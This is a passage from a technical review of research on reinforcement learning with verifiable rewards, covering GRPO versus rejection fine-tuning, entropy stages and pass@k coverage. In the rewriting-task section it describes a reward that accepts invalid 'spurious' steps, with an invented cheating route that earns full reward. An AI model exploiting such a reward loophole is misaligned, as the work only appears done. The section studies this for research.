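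Such cases are a small part of the total. Zhang, Lu and colleagues classified 9,099 borrowed tokens from 38 successful solutions to problems that the untrained model had failed 16 times.

| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Other content words, such as paraphrases | 74.7% |
| Mathematical typesetting | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words ("Alright", "Wait") | 2.1% |
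| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re-", as in "Re-examining" | 0.5% |

The three types that most resemble planning (opening and pause words, headers and "Re-") make up 4.6% of the changes. Some of the content words may also direct the solution, so the true share of planning could be higher. Some number changes are plainly execution. For example, in a game where players remove one or four tokens, the untrained model would have had a player remove two, and the trained model corrected this to four.

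Counts don't measure importance, however. A single "Wait" can change the answer by prompting a check the model would otherwise have missed, while fifty typesetting changes may have no effect. Researchers could test this by borrowing only the trained model's tokens that belong to strategic grams, then an equal number of its other tokens, and comparing the accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues propose a narrower version of this test, which would keep only the trained model's reflective words.

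Using the list of strategic grams for this would cause problems of its own. "Alright" is on the list, so the first borrowed word would count as planning, although it doesn't commit the model to any particular method. That word may work partly by correcting a formatting problem, because in 43% of the solutions it replaced "Assistant", which looks like a continuation of the chat template rather than the start of an answer. The list also includes "perhaps" and "maybe", and the trained model replaced "perhaps" with "maybe" 1,309 times, which doesn't change the plan.

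Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested whether planning words help by themselves and found that they don't. They made the untrained model write "Wait" whenever it began a section header right after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. When they inserted "Wait" wherever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, accuracy was 6.3%, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses "Wait" almost six times per solution, so the number of insertions can't be what lowered accuracy. The insertion rules were crude, but the results show that reflective words help only in the right places.

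Even a well-placed pause may not lead to a correct answer. On a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the untrained model assumed that the diagonals ran along the axes. The trained model's "Wait" led to a correct doubt about this assumption, but the solution kept it anyway and reached the wrong answer.

The joint procedure's results are also relevant to the finding in other studies that RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model produces. Among 16 attempts at a problem, the untrained model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the joint procedure 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the joint procedure solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the untrained one. The confidence interval for its lead over the trained model is 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the untrained model could be due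 to chance. Most of the gain in accuracy from training therefore doesn't require losing as much variety as the trained model did.

None of this shows when the model learned to make its useful choices, because the trained model came from a single checkpoint, at step 460. Its training accuracy had risen from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50% to 54% after about 150. Repeating the procedure with checkpoints from steps 50 and 150 would help test whether planning drives the later gains. If it does, the tokens that help at step 50 should mostly concern format and routine steps, and the extra benefit from later checkpoints should come mainly from tokens that redirect the solution.

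## A controlled experiment in which every reasoning step can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe of University College London trained a model on a small invented language with known rules. A program can classify every step the model takes, so the researchers didn't have to infer its skills from its wording. Early in training, the model relied on the single moves it knew from pretraining. Later, it learned valid shortcuts that each replace several moves.

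The reward, the mix of problems and the response limit stayed the same throughout, so the order is hard to attribute to the experimenters' schedule. The result is weaker evidence about planning in mathematics, because the model could solve the harder problems within the response limit only by using shortcuts.

### The rewriting task

The language has 20 letters. Each letter has one to three expansions, which are strings of two to six letters that can replace it. No two letters share an expansion, so each expansion contracts back to only one letter.

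Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer language model on chains of 5 to 50 random moves with no goal. Each move expands one letter or contracts one string. The pretraining data therefore contained many single moves but no shortcuts.

They then trained it with GRPO on a task with a goal. A program repeatedly expands a target letter into a longer word, and the model has to contract the word back to the target within 256 tokens. The reward is 1 if the attempt ends with the target and each step starts from the word the previous step produced, and 0 otherwise. The intermediate steps don't have to obey the rules of the language for the attempt to earn the reward.

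In this example, the model has to reduce dffae to a using three rules: b → dff, c → ae and a → bc. The table shows four ways to do it, the last of which is an invented example of cheating.

| Route | Kinds of step |
|---|---|
| dffae → bae → bc → a | three primitive contractions |
| dffae → bae → a | one primitive, then one macro |
| dffae → bc → a | one parallel, then one primitive |
| dffae → ba → a | two spurious |

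A primitive contraction applies one rule, such as dff → b. A macro contraction combines moves that depend on each other, as when bae becomes a because ae contracts to c and the resulting bc contracts to a. A parallel contraction makes several independent moves at once, such as dff → b and ae → c. Any other rewrite is spurious. No sequence of contractions turns dffae into ba, or ba into a, yet the route dffae → ba → a earns the same reward as the others.

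A problem's difficulty depends on whether primitive contractions alone can solve it within the 256-token limit. At difficulty 1, they can. A difficulty 2 problem takes one more primitive contraction than the limit allows, a difficulty 3 problem takes two more, and so on up to difficulty 5. The training problems were 60% difficulty 1, 20% difficulty 2 and 20% difficulty 3. Difficulties 4 and 5 appeared only in tests.

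### From single moves to shortcuts

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved few of the test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

| Difficulty | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Zero successes in 16,384 attempts at one difficulty level suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 5,500. After GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The four problems it had already solved at difficulties 2 and 3 are also informative. Primitive contractions can't solve them in time, so the pretrained model must have written an occasional shortcut, valid or not. (Whether such results amount to new ability is a separate dispute.)

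Primitive contractions dominated the successful attempts early in the GRPO run. Macro use began to rise around iteration 5,000, and macros overtook primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and became steadily more common. Each macro replaces at least two primitive contractions, so when the two were equally common, macros accounted for at least twice as many contractions as the primitive steps did.

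Primitive contractions came first partly because the pretraining data contained nothing else. The delay before the macros is more informative, because 40% of the training problems required shortcuts from the first iteration. The changeover was also gradual, as macros took the lead about 7,500 iterations after they first began to rise. The experiment provides little evidence about a formatting phase, because the model had already learned the notation in pretraining.

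Abdulsalam and colleagues also tracked individual macros, such as bae → a. They counted a macro as discovered when it first appeared at a checkpoint and as reused when it appeared again at a later one. New macros appeared throughout the run, most often around iteration 10,000. By the end, most macros the model wrote were ones it had used before. The researchers conclude that the model had built up a stable repertoire and was no longer relying on lucky one-off shortcuts.

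Some of the rise in reuse would happen anyway, because the list of discovered macros can only grow. The paper's example grammar has 38 rules, which allow about 200 macros that combine two contractions. Even a model that chose macros at random would reuse them more and more often. The late success on hard problems is better evidence that the macros had become reliable.

The difficulty levels differ in the number of steps, so success at difficulties 4 and 5 may largely reflect an ability to handle longer problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn that researchers often confuse this ability with combining known skills in new ways.

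### Training on successes alone

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate successful ones. Both methods sampled four attempts per problem from the current model and used the same reward.

RFT improved faster at first, especially on the easier problems, and then levelled off. GRPO started more slowly but kept improving and overtook RFT. Its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

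Under GRPO, macros and parallel contractions became more common while spurious steps stayed rare. RFT also produced many non-primitive steps, but most were spurious, and the spurious share stayed high throughout the run. Trying more shortcuts therefore does not explain why GRPO did better.

#### How GRPO treats a step that appears in both successes and failures

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short derivation. Suppose n of the G attempts at a problem succeed. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so the advantages are

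A⁺ = √((G − n)/n) for each success

A⁻ = −√(n/(G − n)) for each failure

Now take any feature of an attempt, such as a particular spurious step, and suppose that it appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The advantages of the attempts that contain it add up to

k⁺A⁺ + k⁻A⁻ = √(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign of the bracket, which is the feature's share among successes minus its share among failures, determines the direction. GRPO therefore makes a feature more likely if it is more common among successes than among failures, and less likely if the reverse is true.

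These invented cases use groups of four, as in the experiment:

| Attempts that succeed | Step | Successes containing it | Failures containing it | GRPO's total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | useful macro | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +2.00 |
| 2 of 4 | spurious step | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | spurious step | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | +0.58 |

RFT would train the model to imitate the step in all three cases, because it appears in at least one successful attempt in each. GRPO suppresses the spurious step in the second case but reinforces it in the third. When only one attempt succeeds, every step in it appears in 100% of the successes, so GRPO can't suppress any of them. On hard problems, GRPO must therefore suppress spurious steps mainly through groups in which they appear only in failures.

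The derivation leaves out clipping, differences in length between attempts, and the penalty for drifting from the original model. It also shows that GRPO doesn't favour steps because they are valid, so a spurious step that usually led to the target would become more common. In this language, most spurious steps probably fail because they produce a word that no longer contracts to the target.

That explanation works best if the model doesn't know the target, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. The main text describes the model as seeing only the word, while an appendix says it also sees the target letter. If the model sees the target, it could jump straight there from the word, and the jump would count as a valid macro because the word was produced by expanding the target. The frequent reuse of macros suggests that the model mostly didn't do this, since whole words would rarely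 recur.

Penalising failures can also discourage good steps that appear in failed attempts. If the right opening move is hard to follow up, it may be more common in failures than in successes, and GRPO will then make it less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect in math training. For many questions, training on correct attempts alone raised the probability of correct responses much more than GRPO did.

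Yet a model can also learn a great deal from its failures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, when trained only with penalties for wrong attempts, reached 94.0% single-attempt accuracy on a set of competition problems, compared with 93.9% after GRPO.

#### Other possible reasons for the gap

RFT also indirectly discourages bad steps somewhat. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making successful attempts more likely makes all the others less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT on the current model's attempts would move the model in the same direction as directly optimising the average reward. The gap must therefore come from the limits of real training, where each method uses only a few attempts per problem and makes larger updates.

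The methods also weight easy problems differently. If all four attempts at a problem succeed, RFT trains on all four, while GRPO gets no signal. RFT may therefore spend much of its training on problems that primitive contractions can solve, which would slow the spread of shortcuts. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of penalising failures.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar crossover on math problems in natural language. A refined version of RFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed around iteration 100 and finished slightly behind. They attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which leaves the model with fewer approaches to try. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept entropy more stable and improved RFT's later results, even though the model still learned only from successes. *Rethinking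 Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports that training on successes alone rapidly lowers entropy.

Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that a loss of exploration can't be the main problem in their task, because RFT kept trying many shortcuts. The two explanations may apply to different tasks.

The size of GRPO's advantage also varies. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles that apply a series of operations to a range of whole numbers. Its RFT trained the model to imitate successful attempts sampled once from the untrained model. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) taught a Llama model 25 functions that transform strings of letters, then trained it to predict the result of applying two of them in a row. The model was tested on combinations of functions it had not practised combining.

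| Test | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Math benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Number puzzles | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Two string functions in a row | 15% | 64% |
| Three string functions in a row | at most 2.6% | 27% |

The first two rows come from Xiong and colleagues, the third from Chaudhry and the last two from Yuan and colleagues. GRPO's lead seems larger when the starting model rarely produces a complete correct solution, as in the rewriting task. Most of GRPO's gain on the number puzzles also came from the hardest third. The first row is weak evidence either way, because Qwen2.5-Math improves considerably even with random rewards.

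Penalising failures is only one difference between the methods in these experiments. Chaudhry repeated RFT for three rounds, drawing new attempts from the improved model each time, and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. GRPO also used a higher learning rate, drew new attempts at each of its 300 steps and used more attempts in total, so the remaining 7.7 points have several possible causes.

### What the model needs from pretraining

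Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data to find out what starting point GRPO needs. They gave contractions a weight, ρ, relative to expansions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance that the next move is the contraction is 1/4 when ρ = 1 and 4/7 when ρ = 4. A higher ρ makes contractions more common overall and more likely to follow one another.

With a low ρ, the model never reliably learned macros or parallel contractions during GRPO. With a higher ρ, it learned them earlier and used them more. To separate the number of contractions from their arrangement, Abdulsalam and colleagues built another dataset with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved much like the ρ = 1 model. They conclude that the model must first see sustained sequences of contractions, which GRPO can then compress.

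This makes sense, since a model that has often seen bae → bc → a only has to leave out the middle word. But such a model may also solve more problems at the start of GRPO and get more reward to learn from. The experiment doesn't show which advantage matters more.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) provides some support for the second possibility. In experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints reliably performed every basic operation but failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After a modest amount of training on examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

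The choice of practice problems also matters. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but left accuracy near zero on problems that apply three or more functions in a row. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for problems about data structures: training on separate skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them. So a model that has learned to do routine steps reliably doesn't automatically enter a later phase. It also needs problems that reward combining the steps, and it has to solve some of them by chance.

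### Boolean circuits

In the rewriting language, a macro is a fixed string of letters, so the model might just memorise the ones that earn rewards. To test whether a larger model can learn shortcuts as general operations, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logical operations on true-or-false values.

The experiment used meaningless tokens as names for the operations, so that the model couldn't just recall standard simplifications. The model first learned from worked examples what each token does and how to simplify one operation at a time. GRPO then rewarded it for reaching the correct final answer within 128 tokens. Some circuits could be simplified one operation at a time within this limit, but others required the model to use one to four fewer lines.

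Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved the others, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 that required saving two, 6 that required saving three and 4 that required saving four. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none depended on an invalid step.

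Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't reuse a memorised string. The next table shows how often the model applied four general shortcuts correctly on test circuits where they were available. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Shortcut | Required in GRPO training? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
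| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The third shortcut is new but closely related to the two above it. In all three, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can drop it. The fourth works for a different reason, and the model never used it. Through GRPO, the model learned operations that it could apply to new variables and to a similar case, but it showed no sign of a broader ability to invent shortcuts.

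The circuit experiment supports the claim that GRPO can teach valid shortcuts to a pretrained language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues don't report a timeline or an RFT comparison for this experiment, so it provides no evidence about when the shortcuts appear or about RFT.

### What carries over to mathematics in natural language

The response limit matters more in these experiments than in most math training because, on problems above difficulty 1, a model that carries out every primitive step perfectly still gets no reward. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) analyses a similar pressure in training where a model answers several problems within one shared token limit. Unnecessary reasoning lowers the reward, even without an explicit length penalty, because it leaves fewer tokens for later answers.

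Macros might still appear under a generous token limit, since shorter solutions offer fewer chances to make a mistake. If each step is right 98% of the time, a 20-step solution is entirely correct 67% of the time and a 10-step solution 82% of the time. Repeating the rewriting experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens would show whether this weaker incentive is enough to produce macros. Yuan and colleagues found that models can learn to combine skills without a limit designed to force shortcuts, but their models didn't have to compress several steps into one.

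Pressure to be brief can also harm reasoning in natural language. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a method that rewards short responses. The model's performance held up for about 200 training steps, then declined as its responses kept getting shorter. After more than 600 steps, it had stopped writing any reasoning. In the rewriting task, a model that skips necessary work usually ends on the wrong letter, but in mathematics it can sometimes guess or recall the right answer. The final reward is therefore a less reliable filter for valid reasoning steps in mathematics.

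A macro also differs from the planning that Wang and colleagues measured when they reported a shift from execution to planning. In algebra, a macro would be going straight from 2(x + 3) = 10 to x = 2. Their method would class all of this compressed procedure as execution, because it contains no strategic phrase that selects a procedure, such as "let's try a different approach". Choosing which moves to combine may require looking ahead, but the classification of steps doesn't measure that.

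The changes in solution length also went in opposite directions. The rewriting model's late gains came from doing more in each step, whereas the solutions in Wang and colleagues' runs grew longer as their strategic phrases became more varied. GRPO also lengthened the solutions to Chaudhry's number puzzles, and more of them reached the limit of 4,352 tokens. The rewriting study therefore supports a general version of the phase account, in which a model first relies on familiar steps and later learns more powerful procedures built from them. It doesn't support the more specific claim that the later procedures are plans.

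## Other ways of dividing a run: entropy, exploration and the range of solvable problems

Researchers must classify the model's tokens or steps before they can divide a run into execution and planning. Other divisions don't require this classification because they are based on accuracy and token entropy, on the probabilities of competing choices, or on the number of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

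These divisions conflict on when a model's range of solvable problems widens. One theory places the widening late in the run, while *Ring-Zero*, the report on models of up to a trillion parameters, places it early. The direct measurements support an early widening, but in several runs the problems the model stopped being able to solve outnumbered the ones it became able to solve.

### A rising stage and a plateau

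Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 90,000 math problems. They divide the run into a rising stage, in which accuracy rose quickly while token entropy fell, and a plateau stage, in which both flattened. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* is a longer report by the same group with the same stage results, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

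In the rising stage, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones, and their entropy fell faster. It fell fastest on tokens that appeared only in wrong answers. The tokens with the largest drops included "ornament", "whim" and "flirt", which have little to do with mathematics, while digits, operators and typesetting commands became more common. Three kinds of defect also became rarer:

- answers with no box or several boxes, which the researchers found by counting the box command
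- garbled, repetitive or irrelevant text, which a larger Qwen model identified
- mixed languages, which they detected by searching for Chinese characters

The rising stage therefore includes learning to follow the format, stay on the subject and write in one language. It may also include better arithmetic, but these counts can't show that.

During the plateau, an update changed the probability of over 99% of tokens by less than 0.06. The larger changes fell mainly on high-entropy tokens, which became more likely in right answers and less likely in wrong ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that late progress comes mainly from resolving uncertainty at the points where a solution can branch.

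The 99% figure is weaker evidence for a distinct stage than it seems. A token with a probability of 0.97 can rise by only 0.03, and many tokens in a solution are nearly certain at any point in training. Small changes also add up: a gain of 0.001 per update becomes 0.1 after 100 updates. The same figure for the rising stage would show how much the pattern of updates had changed.

Deng and colleagues also compared types of token among the 20% with the largest changes in the plateau.

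| Type of token | Examples | Reported proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | numbers, operators, variables | 0.039 |
| Metacognitive | "wait", "let's check", "alternatively" | 0.034 |
| Semantic support | "the", "problem", "correct" | 0.033 |
| Logical structuring | "but", "therefore", "first" | 0.031 |

The proportions add up to only 0.137, so they can't be shares of a single total. They are also close together, with symbols slightly higher than metacognitive words, which direct a solution. If late learning were mostly about planning, one would expect metacognitive words to have the highest proportion. The result doesn't rule out planning, because a choice of method can first appear as an equation, but it provides no evidence that routine steps have stopped changing.

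Another experiment tested where in an answer the choice of token matters. The researchers replaced one token with the model's most likely alternative, generated 32 continuations from each version, and compared their accuracy. Replacing an uncertain token changed accuracy considerably near the beginning of an answer but made little difference near the end. Yet giving extra credit to late tokens during training improved accuracy more than giving it to early ones. Extra training therefore may not help most on the tokens that most influence the outcome, which is a reason to be cautious about any method that gives planning tokens more weight.

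### Whether accuracy has to level off when entropy does

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* cites an earlier finding that reward R depends on token entropy H roughly as

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the run. The reward approaches its maximum, b − a, as entropy approaches zero. A run that follows this formula would climb and then flatten as its entropy ran out, even if the model went on learning the same kind of thing throughout.

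Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, show that the exchange of entropy for accuracy isn't fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for uncertainty that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value of about 0.37. Entropy still fell sharply at first, but then recovered and stayed near that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. The ordinary run therefore levelled off before reaching the limit of what the model could learn.

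Entropy is also a poor guide to progress in mathematical ability. Its correlation with average accuracy was −0.23 on AIME 2024 and +0.12 on MATH-500. The correlation was stronger on a coding benchmark, at −0.80, although the training used only mathematics.

The two groups seem to disagree about what lowers entropy. Deng and colleagues emphasise wrong answers, while Jin and colleagues find that tokens with positive advantages contribute most to the collapse. Both findings can be true, because reinforcing right answers can also make the model more certain when it writes wrong ones. If so, the rapid fall in entropy on wrong answers doesn't show what caused it, and is weak evidence that penalties for wrong answers drive early learning.

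### Exploitation before exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploitation means repeating what already earns reward, and exploration means trying alternatives that might earn more. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that a run moves from exploitation to exploration, and that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink in the first phase and expand if training continues into the second.

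Their theory starts with a single choice. The model gives each possible action v a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities π(v). The expected change in an action's logit z(v) after one update is

E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the sum runs over all the other actions u. The bracket equals the action's advantage minus the average advantage of all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The push on an action is thus proportional to its probability multiplied by how much better than average it is. A rare action gets only a small push, however good it is, because the model seldom samples it.

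Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of three actions, from which the model samples two at each update. One common action earns some reward, another common action earns none, and a rare action earns the most. The next table shows the push on each action at three moments, using invented rewards and probabilities. Each push is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, leaving out the learning rate.

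| Action | Reward | Start | Good action saturated | Better action spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, good | 0.5 | 50%, push +0.120 | 98%, push 0 | 90%, push −0.036 |
| Rare, better | 1 | 1%, push +0.007 | 1%, push +0.005 | 9%, push +0.041 |
| Common, useless | 0 | 49%, push −0.127 | 1%, push −0.005 | 1%, push −0.005 |

At the start, the model mostly learns to prefer the good action to the useless one. Once it chooses the good action 98% of the time, that action earns the average reward of 0.5, so training stops reinforcing it. The probability of the better action keeps rising slowly. This raises the average reward above 0.5, and the model begins to move away from the good action.

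The better action's probability grows slowly at first because the action is rare, and grows quickly only once the model samples it often. Saturation doesn't speed up this growth in these figures, since the push on the better action is slightly smaller in the middle column than at the start. At 1%, a model that samples two actions per update tries the better action about once in 50 updates. In the meantime, updates that reinforce other actions can make it rarer still.

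#### What the theory assumes

The second stage happens only if a rare action earns more than the good action the model usually takes. RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward. If two correct methods both earn 1 and the model uses one 99% of the time and the other 1%, the average reward is already 1, so training favors neither method and the rare one never takes over.

Yao and colleagues justify unequal rewards with the importance ratio, a weight that corrects for sampling attempts from a slightly older copy of the model. But their derivation assumes that this ratio is close to 1. A choice early in a solution would be a more natural source of unequal rewards. If one approach leads to the right answer half the time and another every time, their expected rewards are 0.5 and 1, as in the table. Under this reading, the theory could describe a late improvement in planning.

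The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* makes this connection, using the theory to explain why basic skills might come before planning. However, the theory doesn't distinguish plans from routine steps, so a rare but better way of doing a calculation would follow the same curve. The main derivation also treats an answer as a single token and leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

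#### Tests on real models

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They measured pass@k only for the untrained and final models, so their results can't show when the range of solvable problems widened or shrank.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before → after GRPO | Pass@256, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.7% → 53.3% | 88.0% → 72.6% |
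| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 13.6% → 22.6% | 66.7% → 73.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 6.4% → 9.2% | 46.7% → 46.7% |
| Llama, AMC 2023 | 23.4% → 31.1% | 100% → 87.5% |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 6.9% → 15.7% | 50.0% → 40.0% |
| Llama, AIME 2025 | 0.4% → 0.6% | 36.7% → 16.7% |

Only one of the six comparisons shows a wider range after GRPO, and it amounts to two more problems out of 30.

Token entropy comes closest to showing two stages. Qwen's entropy on the MATH test set collapsed with GRPO, but it fell and then rose with three other methods: GSPO, which clips whole attempts instead of single tokens, and versions of GRPO and GSPO that learn only from below-average attempts. Such a rise can accompany a wider range of solvable problems, but it isn't enough to produce one. On MATH-500, pass@256 ended between 72.2% and 73.4% with all three methods, about 15 points below the untrained model. On AIME 2025, the version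 of GRPO that learns only from below-average attempts raised pass@256 from 46.7% to 66.7%, a gain of six problems.

### Discovery before sharpening

*Ring-Zero* reports the opposite order. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. The paper calls the first part "discovery", because the model starts solving problems it had not solved before, and the second "sharpening", because the model becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve.

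The report uses "discovery" in a limited sense, since it describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant in the pretrained model and states that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond what pretraining supplied. Pass@1024 can't separate a new ability from a rare one that has become less rare. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%.

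The early rise may also come partly from the model learning the answer format. The researchers started from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, and such models often fail to finish an answer in the required form. Learning the format probably also explained much of the early rise in Zhou and Li's Countdown run. *Ring-Zero* also raised the response limit in steps during training, which could have allowed the model to solve problems that need long solutions.

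The later levelling off is also ambiguous. The trillion-parameter model eventually reached a pass@1 of 89.1% on AIME 2024. If pass@1024 was measured on a benchmark where the model did this well, it may have stopped rising because few unsolved problems remained. The text accompanying the curve doesn't specify the benchmark, or whether the curve is for this model or the smaller 104-billion-parameter model.

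### When problems enter and leave the model's range

Average pass@k can hide gains on some problems and losses on others, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 140 steps, or about 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight attempts per problem. They counted a problem as within the model's range if the model solved it in at least one of 256 attempts.

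The number of newly solvable problems peaked early, while the number of problems the model could no longer solve grew as training continued. The averages over the Minerva and Olympiad benchmarks show the net effect.

| Point in training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

This supports *Ring-Zero*'s claim that discovery happens early in the run, but the overall range of solvable problems was already narrower after five passes. Gains and losses overlapped, and the losses were larger.

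Chance accounts for some of the apparent discoveries. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it will fail all 256 attempts in about 60% of tests, so the problem can seem unsolvable at first and solvable later without any learning. But chance alone would produce roughly the same number of false discoveries at every checkpoint, so it doesn't explain why discoveries peaked early.

Chen and colleagues also restricted updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. Such groups give standard GRPO no learning signal, so this experiment used a fixed penalty for wrong answers. Pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Restricting updates to problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can widen the range of solvable problems, and that most updates in ordinary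 training come from problems other than those that every attempt fails.

The reason is that pass@256 saturates quickly. Raising a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that amount. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the best single estimate of p is 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but barely raise pass@256, and they can reduce the model's chances on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that, across three random seeds, the problems the model could solve only by repeated sampling were the fragile ones under training with few attempts.

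### Why the theory and Ring-Zero disagree

#### Model size and training length

Model size doesn't seem to explain the early widening, which also appears in Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and, for solutions to Countdown puzzles, in Zhou and Li's 3-billion-parameter model. But size may affect what happens next, since the range later shrank in these two smaller models, whereas *Ring-Zero* reports that it levelled off. A fair test would measure pass@1024 throughout training for several sizes of the same model.

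Training length is harder to rule out. Yao and colleagues argue that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before exploration has had time to begin, and Chen and colleagues trained for only 140 steps. *Ring-Zero* trained for thousands of steps but describes its pass@1024 measurements as covering early training, so a second rise later remains possible. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the range of solvable problems can widen late in training, though in an artificial task with an invented language.

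Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a longer run on ordinary mathematics. They tested public checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K from step 200 to step 2,600. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that coverage did not shrink. The increase in pass@256 is only three problems out of 128, so it is weak evidence that coverage widened late in the run. The study could not detect any widening before step 200, the first checkpoint tested.

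#### The number of attempts

Bangera and Gupta also found an apparent fall in pass@32, which they attribute to using too few attempts. They measured it on a separate sample of 200 problems, so the choice of problems may explain some of the conflict with the pass@256 result. Still, the number of attempts can change the conclusion. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the usual pattern by polarisation, in which RLVR pushes success rates towards 100% on some problems and lowers them on others.

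| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 26% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |
| Average pass@1024 | 100% | 82% |

The same loss looks half as large with 1,024 attempts as with 256. This could help explain why *Ring-Zero* found a level curve where smaller studies found a decline, but not why the theory places widening late, because the theory's order doesn't depend on a particular number of attempts.

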